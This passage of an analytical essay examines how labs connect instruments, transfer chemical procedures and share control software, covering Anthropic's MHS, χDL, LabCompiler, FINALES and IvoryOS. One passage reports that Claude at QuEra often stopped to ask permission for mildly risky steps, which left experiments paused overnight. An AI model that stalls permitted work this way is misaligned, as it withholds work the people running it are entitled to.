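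Janelia's experience is partly evidence for standards. Virginie Ruetten's microscope at Janelia needed seven programs from different vendors, which had to start in a fixed order. With MHS, any program can read the state of every device from one shared table in the computer's memory. The table reduces the number of links needed, much as a standard reduces the number of adapters. Joining seven programs in pairs would take 21 links, but connecting each program to the table takes only seven. Ruetten reports that adding a camera used to take days and now takes minutes. Much of that saving probably comes from the table, which another Janelia scientist, Arco Bast, came up with and which was the starting point for MHS. In *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026), Bast says that the earlier custom links took weeks of work for a complicated experiment and that the agent speeds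 up the setup.

Anthropic claims that MHS cuts integration from weeks or months to "hours or minutes". The pilots support an estimate of hours, or about a day, for a new instrument. The figure in minutes comes from adding a device to a system that already worked.

QuEra, a quantum computing company, has the most careful measurements, though they are for a script rather than a driver. Its lasers must hold an extremely precise frequency, and when one drifts, somebody has to restore it. Four people had worked for several months on a recovery script that succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. QuEra then set up four Claude instances to repeatedly propose a change, write it, run it on the laser and read the log. After one night of hundreds of unattended attempts, the new script took about six seconds. In a later test with no agent involved, it succeeded 695 times out of 700.

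Lasers are unusually well suited to this method because each attempt takes seconds and the instruments show at once whether it worked. At one result an hour, as on RoboChem-Flex, 700 tests would take 29 days. Claude also could not diagnose faults in QuEra's physical hardware. It often stopped to ask permission for steps it judged slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night.

At Genentech, a biotechnology company, the connections worked, but the agent, Claude, misunderstood what was happening in the liquid. It had to coordinate a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to measure protein, and to find good pipetting speeds. It settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution, which Genentech's specialists considered reasonable. It also recovered on its own when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip. But when the protein solution foamed,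 Claude treated the error as a software fault and tried again in the same well with different settings, which made more foam. People had to tell it to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a reusable skill.

Other laboratories could use that skill, so they may not have to teach it again. A better sensor can also help. At Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, a camera detected bubbles in a tube, and the system searched for other connected devices and proposed spinning the tube in a centrifuge.

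### Operating instruments through their screens

Anthropic says MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, and it is asking manufacturers to add one. Carnegie Mellon's plate reader seems to be an exception, and its driver presumably operates the on-screen program. The ability to control instruments this way may be the most important part of the argument for laboratories with older or closed equipment, because they would not have to replace the instrument or wait for its manufacturer to add an interface.

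*Owl·AuraID 1.0* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for such equipment, including electron microscopes, spectrometers and X-ray scanners. It gives three reasons for having the agent operate the vendor's program through the screen instead of building a command interface around it. The program is often closed, which makes building an interface technically difficult and sometimes legally ambiguous. Ordinary laboratories rarely have the engineers to build and maintain one. And operators make many decisions by looking at a live image or spectrum, which commands alone do not convey.

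Their agent first has to learn from an expert, who carries out the procedure in the vendor's program while the system records mouse movements, key presses and screen changes. The system turns the recording into a skill with adjustable settings and checks along the way. A skill for an electron microscope, for example, has settings for voltage, working distance and magnification. It can also include some of the expert's judgement, such as collecting X-rays for longer if the preview looks noisy.

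Deng and colleagues chose this approach because agents without such training were often unreliable on instrument software they had not seen before, and far from ready for routine use. Giving the agent a manual was not enough to fix this. A procedure can take dozens of steps, and a few difficult ones cause most of the failures. These findings are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which an agent needs only the manual. That evidence may already be out of date, since the models that Deng and colleagues cite, such as GPT-5.4, are older than the GPT-6 Astra that Bai and colleagues used.

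Even if every program still needs an expert's demonstration, this could take little work. An expert who already knows the program might need an afternoon to demonstrate a procedure, while writing a driver would require a programmer. Laboratories with the same microscope and the same version of its software could also share the resulting skill.

### Building the parts that are missing

A driver is of little use if the robot cannot load the sample. Bai and colleagues try to have an agent solve this problem too. Their self-building laboratory starts from a scientific goal, photographs of the room and a list of the devices and their interfaces. GPT-6 Astra uses these to build a three-dimensional simulation of the laboratory and work out which controls and robot skills the experiment still needs. It develops the missing ones in simulation first and then, with a person's approval, on the real equipment.

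The main test was to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, under 48 sets of conditions. The agent wrote a program of 236 commands for the liquid handler. A robot arm then carried the plate to a sealing machine and a plate reader in 19 stages, which required the agent to build a new control for the arm's joints. The cameras were not accurate enough to guide the plate into a tight holder, so the agent learned to find the right position with a force sensor. The plate reader then monitored the reaction for eight hours.

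In other tests, the arm learned to release a spring-loaded lock and open the drawer of a chromatograph that people normally load by hand. When a stirring device had nothing to hold its vials in place, the agent designed a holder, made it on a desktop 3D printer and had a robot install it. This was a small case of mismatched labware, a problem that a standard for commands could not solve.

The agent reasoned too slowly for a chemical procedure, so it saved each successful skill as a script, much as MHS does. Each script runs without the agent until something happens that the script does not cover, and then the agent takes over again.

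However, each instrument in the quantum-dot experiment already had a network interface, a machine-readable description and documentation of the inputs it would accept. Somebody had presumably done much of the integration that agents are supposed to make easy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can extend a connected laboratory than that they can connect one from scratch. The agent coordinated several workstations only in simulation.

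People also remained heavily involved. Some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell failure from success. On RoboChem-Flex, the agent modelled 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes from published files, photographs and videos, but an operator had to help it find the right depth for a needle because the cameras could not show the depth. Agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, or disagreed with each other until a person stepped in.

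Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering effort the system saves, and they list this among their next tests. *BioAgent* (2026), which describes a system that acquires missing skills for biology procedures, also leaves a wider evaluation of teaching effort and reuse to future work.

### How much of the cost agents could remove

The evidence that integration now takes less work comes mostly from partners that Anthropic chose, in accounts published with its announcement. The partners were open about what went wrong, but a laboratory where MHS saved no time would have been less likely to publish an account. Nobody appears to have compared a team that used an agent to connect a set of instruments with a similar team that connected the same set by hand. A fair comparison would count the hours of human work each team needed to get its system to pass the same tests.

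Even a large saving on drivers may only modestly increase the number of laboratories a budget can cover. If agents cut the whole integration cost in the earlier example by 90%, from $500,000 to $50,000 per laboratory, the $12 million budget would pay for 21 laboratories instead of 12. But suppose drivers account for only 40% of that cost, and the rest goes on fitting labware, handling errors and testing. A 90% cut in the cost of drivers would then lower integration to $320,000, and the budget would pay for 14 laboratories. The number could be higher, since QuEra's script and Genentech's tip recovery suggest that agents can also handle some errors.

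Drivers also need upkeep. An update to a vendor's program can break a driver by renaming a command, moving a button or changing a default setting. Suppose a laboratory has 16 types of instrument, each type gets two such updates a year, and a specialist needs two days for each repair. Upkeep then takes 64 working days a year. If an agent and its supervisor can make each repair in two hours, upkeep takes 64 hours a year, or eight working days.

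That calculation assumes somebody notices the change. A renamed command will usually stop the run, but a new default may cause a silent failure, as with the plate washers. A script that runs without an agent is especially at risk unless it checks its own results. Skills that work through the screen have a similar weakness, although Deng and colleagues try to make theirs recognise the state of the program instead of clicking at fixed positions. The first MHS drivers are too new to show how well they keep working after updates.

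### Whether cheap drivers replace standards

If drivers become cheap enough, laboratories might stop caring whether their instruments follow a standard. Take the earlier example of ten control programs and 16 instrument types, and suppose a person needs ten working days to write an adapter, an agent with a supervisor needs a quarter of a day, and testing takes two days either way. These figures are invented, but they show which part of a standard's value would survive:

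| Work | 160 adapters, no standard | 26 adapters, with a standard | Days saved by the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 1,600 days | 260 days | 1,340 |
| Writing with an agent | 40 days | 6.5 days | 33.5 |
| Testing | 320 days | 52 days | 268 |

With hand-written adapters, the standard saves about 1,600 days in all. With agents it saves about 300, and nearly nine-tenths of that is testing. So agents greatly weaken the case for a standard as a way to avoid writing code. They do less to weaken the case for having one well-tested driver that many laboratories share, unless they also make testing cheap. (The example assumes that adapters which pass their tests separately will work together, which is not always true.)

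Writing drivers faster could also make a standard easier to adopt. A standard requires a laboratory with one control program to have an extra adapter, but this hardly matters if the adapter takes a few hours to write instead of two weeks. An agent could also write a standard driver for an instrument that came without one. Competing standards would do less harm too. The developers of SiLA 2 were still updating it in August 2026, and if both it and MHS survive, an agent could write a translator between them.

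Anthropic has built a standard that it wants manufacturers to adopt, rather than relying only on agents that can connect anything. In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (Forlini, 2026), Alek Kemeny, who works on MHS at Anthropic, expects that scientists will eventually buy devices that work with it out of the box. His colleague Jonah Cool says the aim is to avoid locking scientists in to one vendor. An agent that can operate any screen might also reduce lock-in, because a closed interface would do less to keep customers from using other software.

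Manufacturers' support for MHS is still at an early stage. Tecan is adding it to one of its liquid handlers, Universal Robots plans to support it, and Danaher is exploring it. MBF Bioscience's driver for ScanImage is still in testing and not yet available to customers. Anthropic plans to make MHS open source after the preview. When noze checked on 29 August, two days after the launch, Anthropic had not published the specification, a licence or tests to check whether a driver conforms. Developers outside the preview had started their own versions, at least one of them openly as a stopgap until the specification appeared. If incompatible versions spread before it is published, MHS could add to the fragmentation it is meant to reduce.

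Neither a standard nor a driver will supply information that the original procedure left out. Tetsuwan's platform lets a scientist write "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes" without naming a centrifuge, then finds a suitable machine on the network and converts the instruction into that machine's settings. But the force at that speed depends on the rotor's radius, so an agent can reproduce that force on a different centrifuge only if somebody recorded the radius of the original rotor.

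## Whether a written procedure runs on another group's equipment

Written procedures can leave out details such as the radius of a centrifuge's rotor, which is one reason to write them in a machine-readable language with a set place for each detail. Supporters of interoperability hope that two laboratories with a common language can repeat each other's chemistry without rewriting the procedures. People who see physical work as the bottleneck expect the instructions to transfer easily but the chemistry to go wrong anyway, because of damp reagents or a pump that delivers slightly too little.

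The best-known test in chemistry used χDL, the Chemical Description Language from Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow. The group first used it on the Chemputer, its modular robot that makes molecules by pumping liquids through a shared line between flasks, reactors and filters.

### From "add" and "heat" to robot commands

A χDL procedure is a list of steps, each with a name and some properties, such as an amount or a temperature. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution*, by Mehr, Craven and colleagues, describes a 2020 version with 44 types of step, including "add", "separate" and "evaporate". The procedure refers to a "reactor" without specifying which valve or pump leads to it.

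That information is in a separate description of the robot, called the hardware graph. The graph has to list the robot's parts, the connections between them, the temperatures they can reach and the position of each reagent.

Suppose a published procedure calls for adding 125 millilitres of acetic acid with stirring, then heating the mixture at 87 °C for 15 hours. The Chemputer would handle it roughly like this:

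1. Software converts the text into an "add" step and a "heat" step. It shows them as plain sentences, so that a chemist can correct mistakes without programming.
2. The software works out what the steps need: a supply of acetic acid, a route from it to a reactor, a stirrer and a heater that can hold 87 °C.
3. It compares this list with the hardware graph and reports anything missing.
4. A compiler breaks "add" into smaller operations, such as setting the valves, drawing acid into a pump and pushing it into the reactor. "Heat" becomes a temperature setting, a stirring command and a 15-hour wait.
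5. The compiler also inserts operations that the chemist never wrote, such as rinsing the shared line so that leftover acid does not contaminate the next liquid.

A pipetting robot could use the same procedure, but its compiler would turn "add" into picking up a tip, drawing up the acid and releasing it over the vessel.

Mehr and colleagues ran 12 published procedures on the Chemputer. For the anaesthetic lidocaine, they gave the software the original text unchanged. The robot made a solid intermediate, filtered it and heated it with a second reagent, then extracted, precipitated and dried the product. The yield was 53%. People still had to connect every bottle to the position given in the graph. If somebody had swapped two bottles, the robot would have added the wrong chemical without reporting an error.

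The group also ran a different synthesis on a second robot of its own, which takes entirely different commands. That robot could not heat or filter, so it could run only some of the Chemputer's procedures. Mehr and colleagues estimated that six basic hardware modules would be enough for about 60% of 523 published procedures. But they based this estimate only on whether the equipment can perform each operation, not on whether the reaction would work.

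### The 2024 test in two laboratories

Running a procedure on another laboratory's robot is a harder test. In 2024 Cronin's group and Jason Hein's group at the University of British Columbia published such a test (Rauschen et al.). According to the Cronin Group, it covered three synthesis projects. The procedures ran on four hardware configurations across the two laboratories. Canty and Jensen, who were not part of the project, concluded in *Sharing reproducible synthesis recipes* (2024) that χDL had reproduced results on distinct systems almost half a world apart.

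The chemists still had work to do at each site. *AI for Science in Space* notes that they had to investigate differences in materials, drying and crystallisation, and that some operations remained manual. Together, the 2020 and 2024 studies suggest this division of labour:

| Part of the work | What χDL and its software provided | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| Order, amounts, temperatures and times | A precise list of steps | Corrections where the original text was ambiguous |
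| Moving liquids | Commands for pumps and valves | A correct hardware graph and the right bottle in each position |
| Reagents | Names and quantities | The chemicals, and an explanation when different supplies behaved differently |
| Drying and crystallisation | An instruction to do it | A technique that worked on the local equipment |
| Operations the robot lacked | A warning | Manual work |

The clearest problem involved a crystallisation. *Reproducibility in automated chemistry laboratories using computer science abstractions* (Canty and Abolhasani, 2024) reports that two Chemputers using different crystallisation techniques obtained an intermediate in yields of 87% and 47%. At the lower yield, a laboratory needs almost twice as much starting material for the same amount of product. The two machines had the same design and used the same language, but this was not enough to make their yields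 match.

Some of the gap may be luck, because this crystallisation was difficult and partly random. Canty and Abolhasani distinguish repeatability (how little results vary on one set-up) from reproducibility (how well results from different set-ups agree). The technique would clearly matter if repeated runs gave 82–90% on one Chemputer and 42–52% on the other, but one pair of yields would be very weak evidence of that if both machines ranged from 45% to 90%.

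Whether the transfer succeeded also depends on its purpose. A chemist who only needs some of the compound could be satisfied with either yield. A planner that combined yields from both machines could be badly misled, because the 40-point gap is larger than the entire 28.8-point improvement in the fluorine campaign.

### Why the same instruction gives different results

The chemists in the 2024 test also specified the same amount of water to stop a reaction on a Chemputer and on a system with a Kinova robot arm. According to Canty and Abolhasani, the two systems delivered different amounts, which changed the mixture of products.

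Many such differences can affect an "Add" command. A pump may leave liquid in its tubing, while a pipette's accuracy depends on its tip and on how thick or volatile the liquid is. If half a millilitre stays in the tubing, a 50-millilitre addition falls short by 1%, but a 1-millilitre addition falls short by 50%. A procedure that works well on a Chemputer could therefore fail when scaled down, even if every command is correct.

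Reaction time can be just as hard to transfer. In a 10-millilitre flow reactor, a flow of 2 millilitres a minute gives the mixture five minutes to react. If the procedure records only the flow rate, a chemist using an ordinary flask cannot tell when to stop the reaction.

Even in software, a correct procedure can fail on another machine. Canty and Abolhasani give the example of averaging 30,000 and 20,000 by adding them and halving the sum. This produces 25,000 on 32-bit hardware but −7,768 on 16-bit hardware, which cannot store the sum.

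There are several ways to make a procedure language more reliable, though each has a cost:

- **Record more detail**, such as the tip size and pipetting speed. This helps a laboratory with similar equipment, but other robots may have no way to control those settings and may ignore them.
- **Use separate commands** for adding with a pump and adding with a pipette. Anyone who changes equipment then has to change the procedure deliberately, and somebody has to maintain a larger library of commands.
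- **Specify the result**, such as adding acid until the mixture reaches a certain pH. Later versions of χDL allow this, but the robot needs a suitable sensor and the chemist has to know which result matters.
- **Record what actually happened**, for example that a robot dispensed 98.7 milligrams when the procedure asked for 100. The second laboratory must still decide which figure to copy.

The developers of χDL make much stronger claims for it. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) describes the language as hardware-independent and says its procedures can run on any chemical platform with sufficient modules. The Cronin Group's *Chemputer and chemputation formalise a universal chemical synthesis machine* presents a formal framework that treats synthesis as computation. Such a framework can show which procedures a machine can express and carry out in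 principle, but not that two real pumps deliver the same amount of water.

Canty and Abolhasani would welcome consistent interfaces but consider them less important than good documentation of what each instrument can do, which complicates the simplest argument for interoperability. They also doubt that manufacturers could standardise those capabilities, because companies compete by adding and specialising features. Procedures that use common techniques should therefore be easier to move than those that depend on unusual equipment.

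### Yeast in a robotic laboratory

Biological procedures are also harder to transfer because the living material has to be sent along with the instructions. Goldman, Moseley and colleagues (2022), in *Highly-automated, high-throughput replication of yeast-based logic circuit design assessments*, tried to repeat a University of Washington experiment in the robotic laboratory at Strateos. The original researchers had engineered yeast cells to act as logic gates. Cells with an AND gate, for example, should glow brightly only if both inputs are on. The researchers built a separate strain for each of the four input combinations of six gates, making 24 strains.

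The university sent the strains frozen in plates. Goldman and colleagues described the experiment in a fixed format, and software translated it into requests for Strateos's robots. The robotic campaign produced usable data from 4,085 wells, whereas the original study had measured 72, three per strain.

The AND, NAND and XNOR gates broadly matched the original results, including the NAND gate's failure to switch off properly. The OR, NOR and XOR gates behaved differently than in the original study, and the OR gate acted like an AND gate.

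The robots probably did not cause the problem with the OR gate. Its strains lacked the DNA sequences their design called for and looked more like an AND strain, so somebody may have mislabelled them. Strateos had also placed the samples in random positions, which makes a systematic mix-up of wells unlikely. Even with a perfect procedure language, the robots would have run the experiment on the wrong yeast. Checking the strains' DNA on arrival might have caught the problem.

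Goldman and colleagues had to guess at some details. The original paper described diluting a "saturated" culture but did not give its density. It also reported fluorescence in arbitrary units, so the team could not copy the settings used to filter out debris and clumped cells. These gaps made an exact replication impossible, but they may not explain the failed gates. The team varied the temperature, growth medium and starting density and found no clear effect on whether the gates worked.

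Other biologists report trouble transferring procedures. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* notes that replication studies are rare in synthetic biology, and that participants in the best-known ones used identical methods but got markedly different results. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries*, a review of automated facilities for engineering organisms, says that differences in enzymes, reaction conditions and calibration still affect how well DNA assembly works.

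### Translating procedures with AI

AI agents might do much of the work of rewriting a procedure for another robot. This rewriting is harder than writing a driver in that it requires filling gaps in the original procedure without changing the experiment.

Cronin's group has built agents that prepare published reactions to run on the Chemputer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes how the agents extract a reaction from a paper, write it in χDL, identify operations the robot cannot perform and revise the code. The robot then runs the reaction and analyses the product. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes a similar system for experiments in small plates. One AI model puts the written procedure into a structured form, another checks it, and fixed rules then turn it into robot commands. The system took a protein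 measurement from written text to a finished experiment.

Both systems translate text into instructions for one type of robot. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attempt something closer to a general translator in *LabCompiler*, with 45 devices to choose from. Their system checks the procedure for mistakes, rewrites it in a device-independent form using 26 standard actions, and then assigns each part to a machine or a person.

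The device-neutral version scored about 95 out of 100 or better for preserving the original operations, their details and the relations between them. The results were much worse once LabCompiler had to use particular equipment. It assigned 74.7% of the parts to the right device or to a person, and 63.3% of the parts meant for machines produced code that passed the available checks. The code scored only 53.8 for carrying out the intended experiment.

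Describing a procedure without reference to equipment was easier than applying it to a particular machine, where most of the errors occurred. These errors compound, so if they are independent, a procedure with five automated parts would get usable code for all five only about 10% of the time.

LabCompiler also struggled with ambiguous instructions. Li and colleagues replaced some explicit instructions with vague ones, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 microlitres. Even after learning from earlier corrections, LabCompiler scored only 35.3 out of 100 for repairing these errors. The score is low partly because the missing number could not always be recovered, even by a human expert. LabCompiler is supposed to ask a person when the evidence does not support an answer.

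These scores will probably improve. LabCompiler, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced usable code more than twice as often as that model alone, so both a better model and a better process could help. But AI models scored the fidelity of the translations, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the translated experiments worked in a laboratory. Software checks can catch an impossible command, but they would not have predicted the 40-point difference between the two Chemputers.

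### How far the successes generalise

The χDL transfers are good evidence that chemists can avoid rewriting a procedure for every robot, but weaker evidence that most chemistry would work in a new laboratory.

At least two of the four hardware configurations were Chemputers, so the equipment was less varied than a reader might assume. The robot arm made the test more demanding and exposed the problem with the water. A laboratory that bought its equipment without χDL in mind would first need a compiler and an accurate hardware graph.

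The people were also unusually well prepared. Cronin helped design χDL and was an author of the 2024 test, so the second laboratory was working with experts on the language. He also founded Chemify, which is commercialising the technology and, as Futurescot reports, raised $50 million in October 2025. Canty and Jensen had no such interest, so their favourable assessment carries some weight, but they commented on the experiment and did not repeat it.

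Groups also tend to share procedures that already work in their own labs, which leaves out many unreliable reactions. Some groups have not yet shared their procedures. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) describes a team that successfully repeated a gold nanoparticle synthesis on its own system and left testing on other hardware for later.

Failed transfers may go unpublished. Suppose half of all attempts fail, and groups publish 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. About 82% of published transfers would then be successes, compared with 50% of all attempts.

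However, a perfect match is too high a standard, because chemists often struggle to repeat a procedure from an ordinary paper. The fairest comparison would give one group of laboratories the usual written instructions and another group the same procedures in χDL. If both groups had similar trouble with drying and crystallisation, χDL could still be worthwhile because it saves programming.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends reporting the effort that transfer and calibration take, along with human interventions and failed runs, alongside successful syntheses. For the argument about interoperability, the most important detail is how the transfer effort divides between tasks. Suppose a second laboratory needs 20 working days to get a procedure running. A common language could save up to three-quarters of that work if 15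 of the days go on rewriting code, but at most a quarter if they go on reagents, drying and crystallisation. In the second case, a chemist who knows why crystals fail to form would be more useful than another standard.

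## Whether laboratories and their control software can be joined across sites

Two laboratories can help each other even if the same procedure gives different yields on their robots. They can divide up a search, so that each runs different experiments and both learn from all the results, or one can adopt the other's control software for its own chemistry. Reusable software matters more for spreading AI-driven experimentation because it could lower the cost of building a new laboratory, while joint searches mainly affect how fast existing laboratories work.

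### Five laboratories and one search for laser materials

The largest joint campaign looked for carbon-based materials that amplify light in solid-state lasers. According to Zhu and colleagues, laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka made and tested more than 1,000 candidates and found 21 top performers. The University of Toronto contrasts this with 10 to 20 new candidates in the previous few decades, although presumably far fewer people and machines were working on the problem then.

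*Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023) describes how the groups divided the work. Robots at different sites made the molecules, and instruments measured their properties within the same automated workflow. A planner in the cloud used the results to choose the next experiments. After the automated search, the chemists made larger amounts of promising material in Vancouver and sent it to Japan for testing in thin-film devices. People presumably did much of this last stage by hand.

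The campaign was asynchronous, so no laboratory had to wait for the others to finish a round. Suppose one laboratory completes a batch of experiments every day and another needs four days. If they wait for each other, they complete five batches each in 20 days, or ten in total. If they work independently, they complete 25. The disadvantage is that the planner has to choose some of the faster laboratory's experiments before it has the slower one's results.

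The campaign ran on ChemOS 2.0, orchestration software that controls devices through the SiLA 2 standard. Zhu and colleagues, who are promoting their own protocol, LAP, write that joining the sites still took custom work that would not carry over to a new instrument or laboratory. They do not estimate how long this work took.

The search itself lasted two months and involved six teams, according to the Acceleration Consortium (2024), the Toronto-based research network behind it. But the University of Toronto dates the start of the project to 2018, about five years before the first version of the paper. The chemists presumably spent much of that time on reactions and measurements as well as software, so we can't tell from the five years how long integration took, but two months is a poor estimate of how long a similar project would take from scratch.

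It is unclear whether the link between the laboratories stayed in use after the project ended. Strieth-Kalthoff and Hao, who led the work, released the code as *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop (ACDC) Discovery of Organic Laser Materials*. According to a directory of scientific software, the code had not been updated for more than two years, and only one other user had made a working copy on the site that hosts it. This is weak evidence that the link fell out of use, because researchers often stop updating code once a paper is out and may continue the work elsewhere.

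### One reaction in Cambridge and Singapore

*A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories* (Bai, Mosbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller campaign and gives more detail about what can go wrong. The campaign linked robots in Cambridge and Singapore to optimise a well-known reaction between benzaldehyde and acetone. The planner could change the temperature, the reaction time and the amounts of acetone and sodium hydroxide, and it looked for the best trade-offs between high yield and low material cost.

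The two sites shared a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked statements, such as which bottle contains acetone and which pump draws from it. Small programs watched the graph and acted when something changed. (The group calls these programs agents, but they were not language models.) An experiment went roughly like this:

1. A scientist entered the goals and the limits of the search on a web page.
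2. One program read the earlier results from both sites, checked which chemicals were in stock and proposed an experiment.
3. Another program chose suitable equipment at the site.
4. The programs responsible for that equipment translated the proposal into its settings and ran the reaction.
5. A further program calculated the yield and cost from the measurements and added them to the graph, where both sites could use them.

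Before the search, the group checked that the two laboratories gave consistent results under two sets of conditions. This check can miss differences under other conditions that the search covers. If one reactor's heater is accurate at 30 and 40 °C but runs five degrees cold at 60 °C, tests at the two lower temperatures will not reveal the problem. Bai, Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of conditions may not be enough for more complex reactions.

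The laboratories collected 65 results in three days, with a best yield of 93%. The chromatograph in Singapore failed after about ten hours. A shifted peak led the software to calculate a yield of more than 3,500%, which it flagged as abnormal and kept from the planner. The system emailed a developer, and the Singapore equipment stopped contributing to the campaign. The search continued in Cambridge, so connecting the laboratories made it more resilient. However, the experiment is weak evidence of how much faster two laboratories are than one.

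An error in Cambridge was less obvious than the impossible yield in Singapore. A small shift hid the product's peak, and the software recorded a yield of 0% without flagging an error, so the planner treated the result as real. The mistake did little harm because the corrected result would not have been among the best trade-offs.

The shared graph worked, but it took a lot of preparation because the group had to agree on and write formal descriptions of reactions, experiments, laboratories and instruments. The instrument descriptions covered only one make of flow reactor and one kind of chromatograph, so the two sites were probably more alike than two laboratories chosen at random. Their management was also related, since the Singapore laboratory belongs to a research centre that Cambridge set up there.

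That preparation replaced other custom work. In a comparison with existing systems, Bai, Mosbach and colleagues note that ChemOS wraps each device in a SiLA 2 interface, but its central program still has to create job files in the format each device needs and handle data in several other formats. This may have been part of the custom work behind the laser campaign.

The group stopped the search partly because the results were no longer improving much and partly because other projects wanted the equipment. The software outlasted the physical link. In *The Digital Lab Framework as part of The World Avatar*, Rihm, Bai and colleagues (2023) plan to extend the same approach to stock control, building systems and laboratory management. They describe existing tools as "island solutions" that laboratories have to piece together.

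### Battery research through a shared request board

A third project did not require one site to control another's machines. *Brokering between tenants for an international materials acceleration platform* (Vogler, Busk and colleagues, 2023) describes a server called FINALES that works like a request board. A planner posts a request, for example to measure the density of a battery electrolyte. A laboratory that can do the measurement finds the request, carries it out when convenient and posts the result, and the request waits if the laboratory is offline.

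The Cambridge system also had each laboratory fetch its own jobs. Bai, Mosbach and colleagues found that IT staff can worry about the alternative, which is to let outside programs send commands to laboratory equipment through a university or company firewall. Fetching jobs also means that the sites do not need the same drivers. They only have to agree on what a request and a result mean, and each laboratory can operate its instruments in its own way.

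Agreeing on those meanings was the hard part. The first demonstration took place in June 2022, according to its data record, *FINALES (06/2022)*. It involved groups in five countries, but only the laboratory in Ulm, Germany, ran physical experiments. The planner was in Denmark, a company in Germany and Britain ran simulations, and groups in Norway and Switzerland helped with the data descriptions and interfaces. The demonstration took place over two weeks and included an unattended run of about four and a half hours.

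The planner was supposed to find electrolytes with high viscosity and low density. These goals conflicted so strongly that there was little to optimise, but the purpose was to test the connections. The test exposed three problems with them:

- **Undeclared limits.** The laboratory mixed four stock solutions, two with one mole of salt per litre and two with none, so it could not make anything saltier. The planner did not know this and requested mixtures that the laboratory could only approximate, sometimes badly.
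- **Different descriptions of a mixture.** The planner and the simulations described mixtures by their proportions of molecules, while the laboratory measured out volumes. The conversion introduced further errors.
- **Ambiguous fields.** The scientists needed a lot of discussion to agree on how to fill in the standard forms, because each group needed different information.

The first problem resembles the one on RAISE, where the planner could request more ethanol than the platform could mix. In both cases the message was valid but the experiment was impossible. Vogler and colleagues recommend that each laboratory declare its limits when it connects, along with any charges for using its equipment. They also want each result to carry a quality rating, so that a planner can ignore unreliable measurements. Such a rating would not have caught the false zero in Cambridge, because the software there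 had not detected any error.

After the first demonstration of FINALES, the group rebuilt the server and used it for a second study, *Autonomous battery optimisation by deploying distributed experiments and simulations* (2024). This time it ran two searches at once on the same equipment, one for electrolytes that conduct well and one for battery cells that last longer. The conductivity search rediscovered known trends, which is a useful check but not a new finding. Both studies belonged to the same European research programme, so they show that a link can last while its partners have a common project, but not whether it would last without one.

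### Control software at a second laboratory

Sharing control software should be easier than running a joint campaign, because the second laboratory can use it without coordinating with the first. But the software needs drivers for the second laboratory's instruments.

*Enabling Modular Autonomous Feedback-Loops in Materials Science through Hierarchical Experimental Laboratory Automation* (Rahmanian, Flowers and colleagues, 2022) describes HELAO, control software that groups at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology developed together. It has three levels. Drivers operate individual devices, actions combine their functions into steps such as "move to sample", and an orchestrator runs the actions in order.

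The groups had connected 13 hardware devices by 2022. Some accepted text commands over a serial cable, others used network messages or the manufacturer's code library, and one battery tester needed a script that imitates key presses and mouse clicks. Both groups had a scanning droplet cell, which makes electrochemical measurements by touching a droplet to a surface. Karlsruhe's used a Lang positioning system and an Autolab electrochemical controller, while Caltech's used Galil and Gamry equipment. Two laboratories with the same kind of instrument could therefore share the orchestrator and much of the workflow, but none of the drivers for this equipment.

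HELAO's published demonstration ran two similar instruments in one laboratory, one in a fume hood and the other in a glovebox, so it did not test a link between the two institutions. A mathematical function supplied the measurements. Running the instruments in parallel took 2,424 seconds, compared with 3,856 seconds in sequence, a speedup of about 1.6 times. The demonstration is good evidence that one program can coordinate two instruments, but it does not show how much work a third laboratory would need to do to adopt HELAO.

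In a wider test, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025, *IvoryOS*) installed the IvoryOS software on six autonomous laboratories, some in Jason Hein's group at the University of British Columbia and others at the company Telescope Innovations. IvoryOS inspects a laboratory's existing Python code and turns each function into a form on a web page. For example, a function for dispensing a liquid becomes a form with boxes for the volume and speed. Users can arrange these functions into a workflow and let a standard Bayesian optimiser choose the settings.

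Installing IvoryOS takes 10 to 30 minutes once somebody has written the drivers and the functions that use them. If writing those took 40 working days, the lab would still need the 40 days, and IvoryOS would save only the time needed to build a user interface. It also adds no safety checks of its own and can run only one step at a time.

The six laboratories, one of them still under construction, had varied equipment, including robot arms, flow reactors and a camera that detects whether a solid has dissolved. In one test, IvoryOS added a planner to a robot that had never had one, and the robot mixed red and blue food colouring to match a target colour. Researchers at both institutions co-wrote the paper, so the test did not show whether people outside the team could install the software as easily.

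The software is also more portable than the workflows people build with it. A workflow written for one laboratory refers to that laboratory's own functions, and another laboratory may have different functions for the same job, or none. Zhang and colleagues hope that language models will eventually translate workflows between laboratories with similar equipment.

Reusing control software can fail even inside one laboratory. *Behind IvoryOS* reports that a working script often stays on one person's laptop because colleagues do not know what the code does or which settings to change. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of sharing the code rather than to the hardware or a lack of programming skill. Web forms can help, but colleagues still need to know which settings make sense for the chemistry.

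### Why synchrotrons share software

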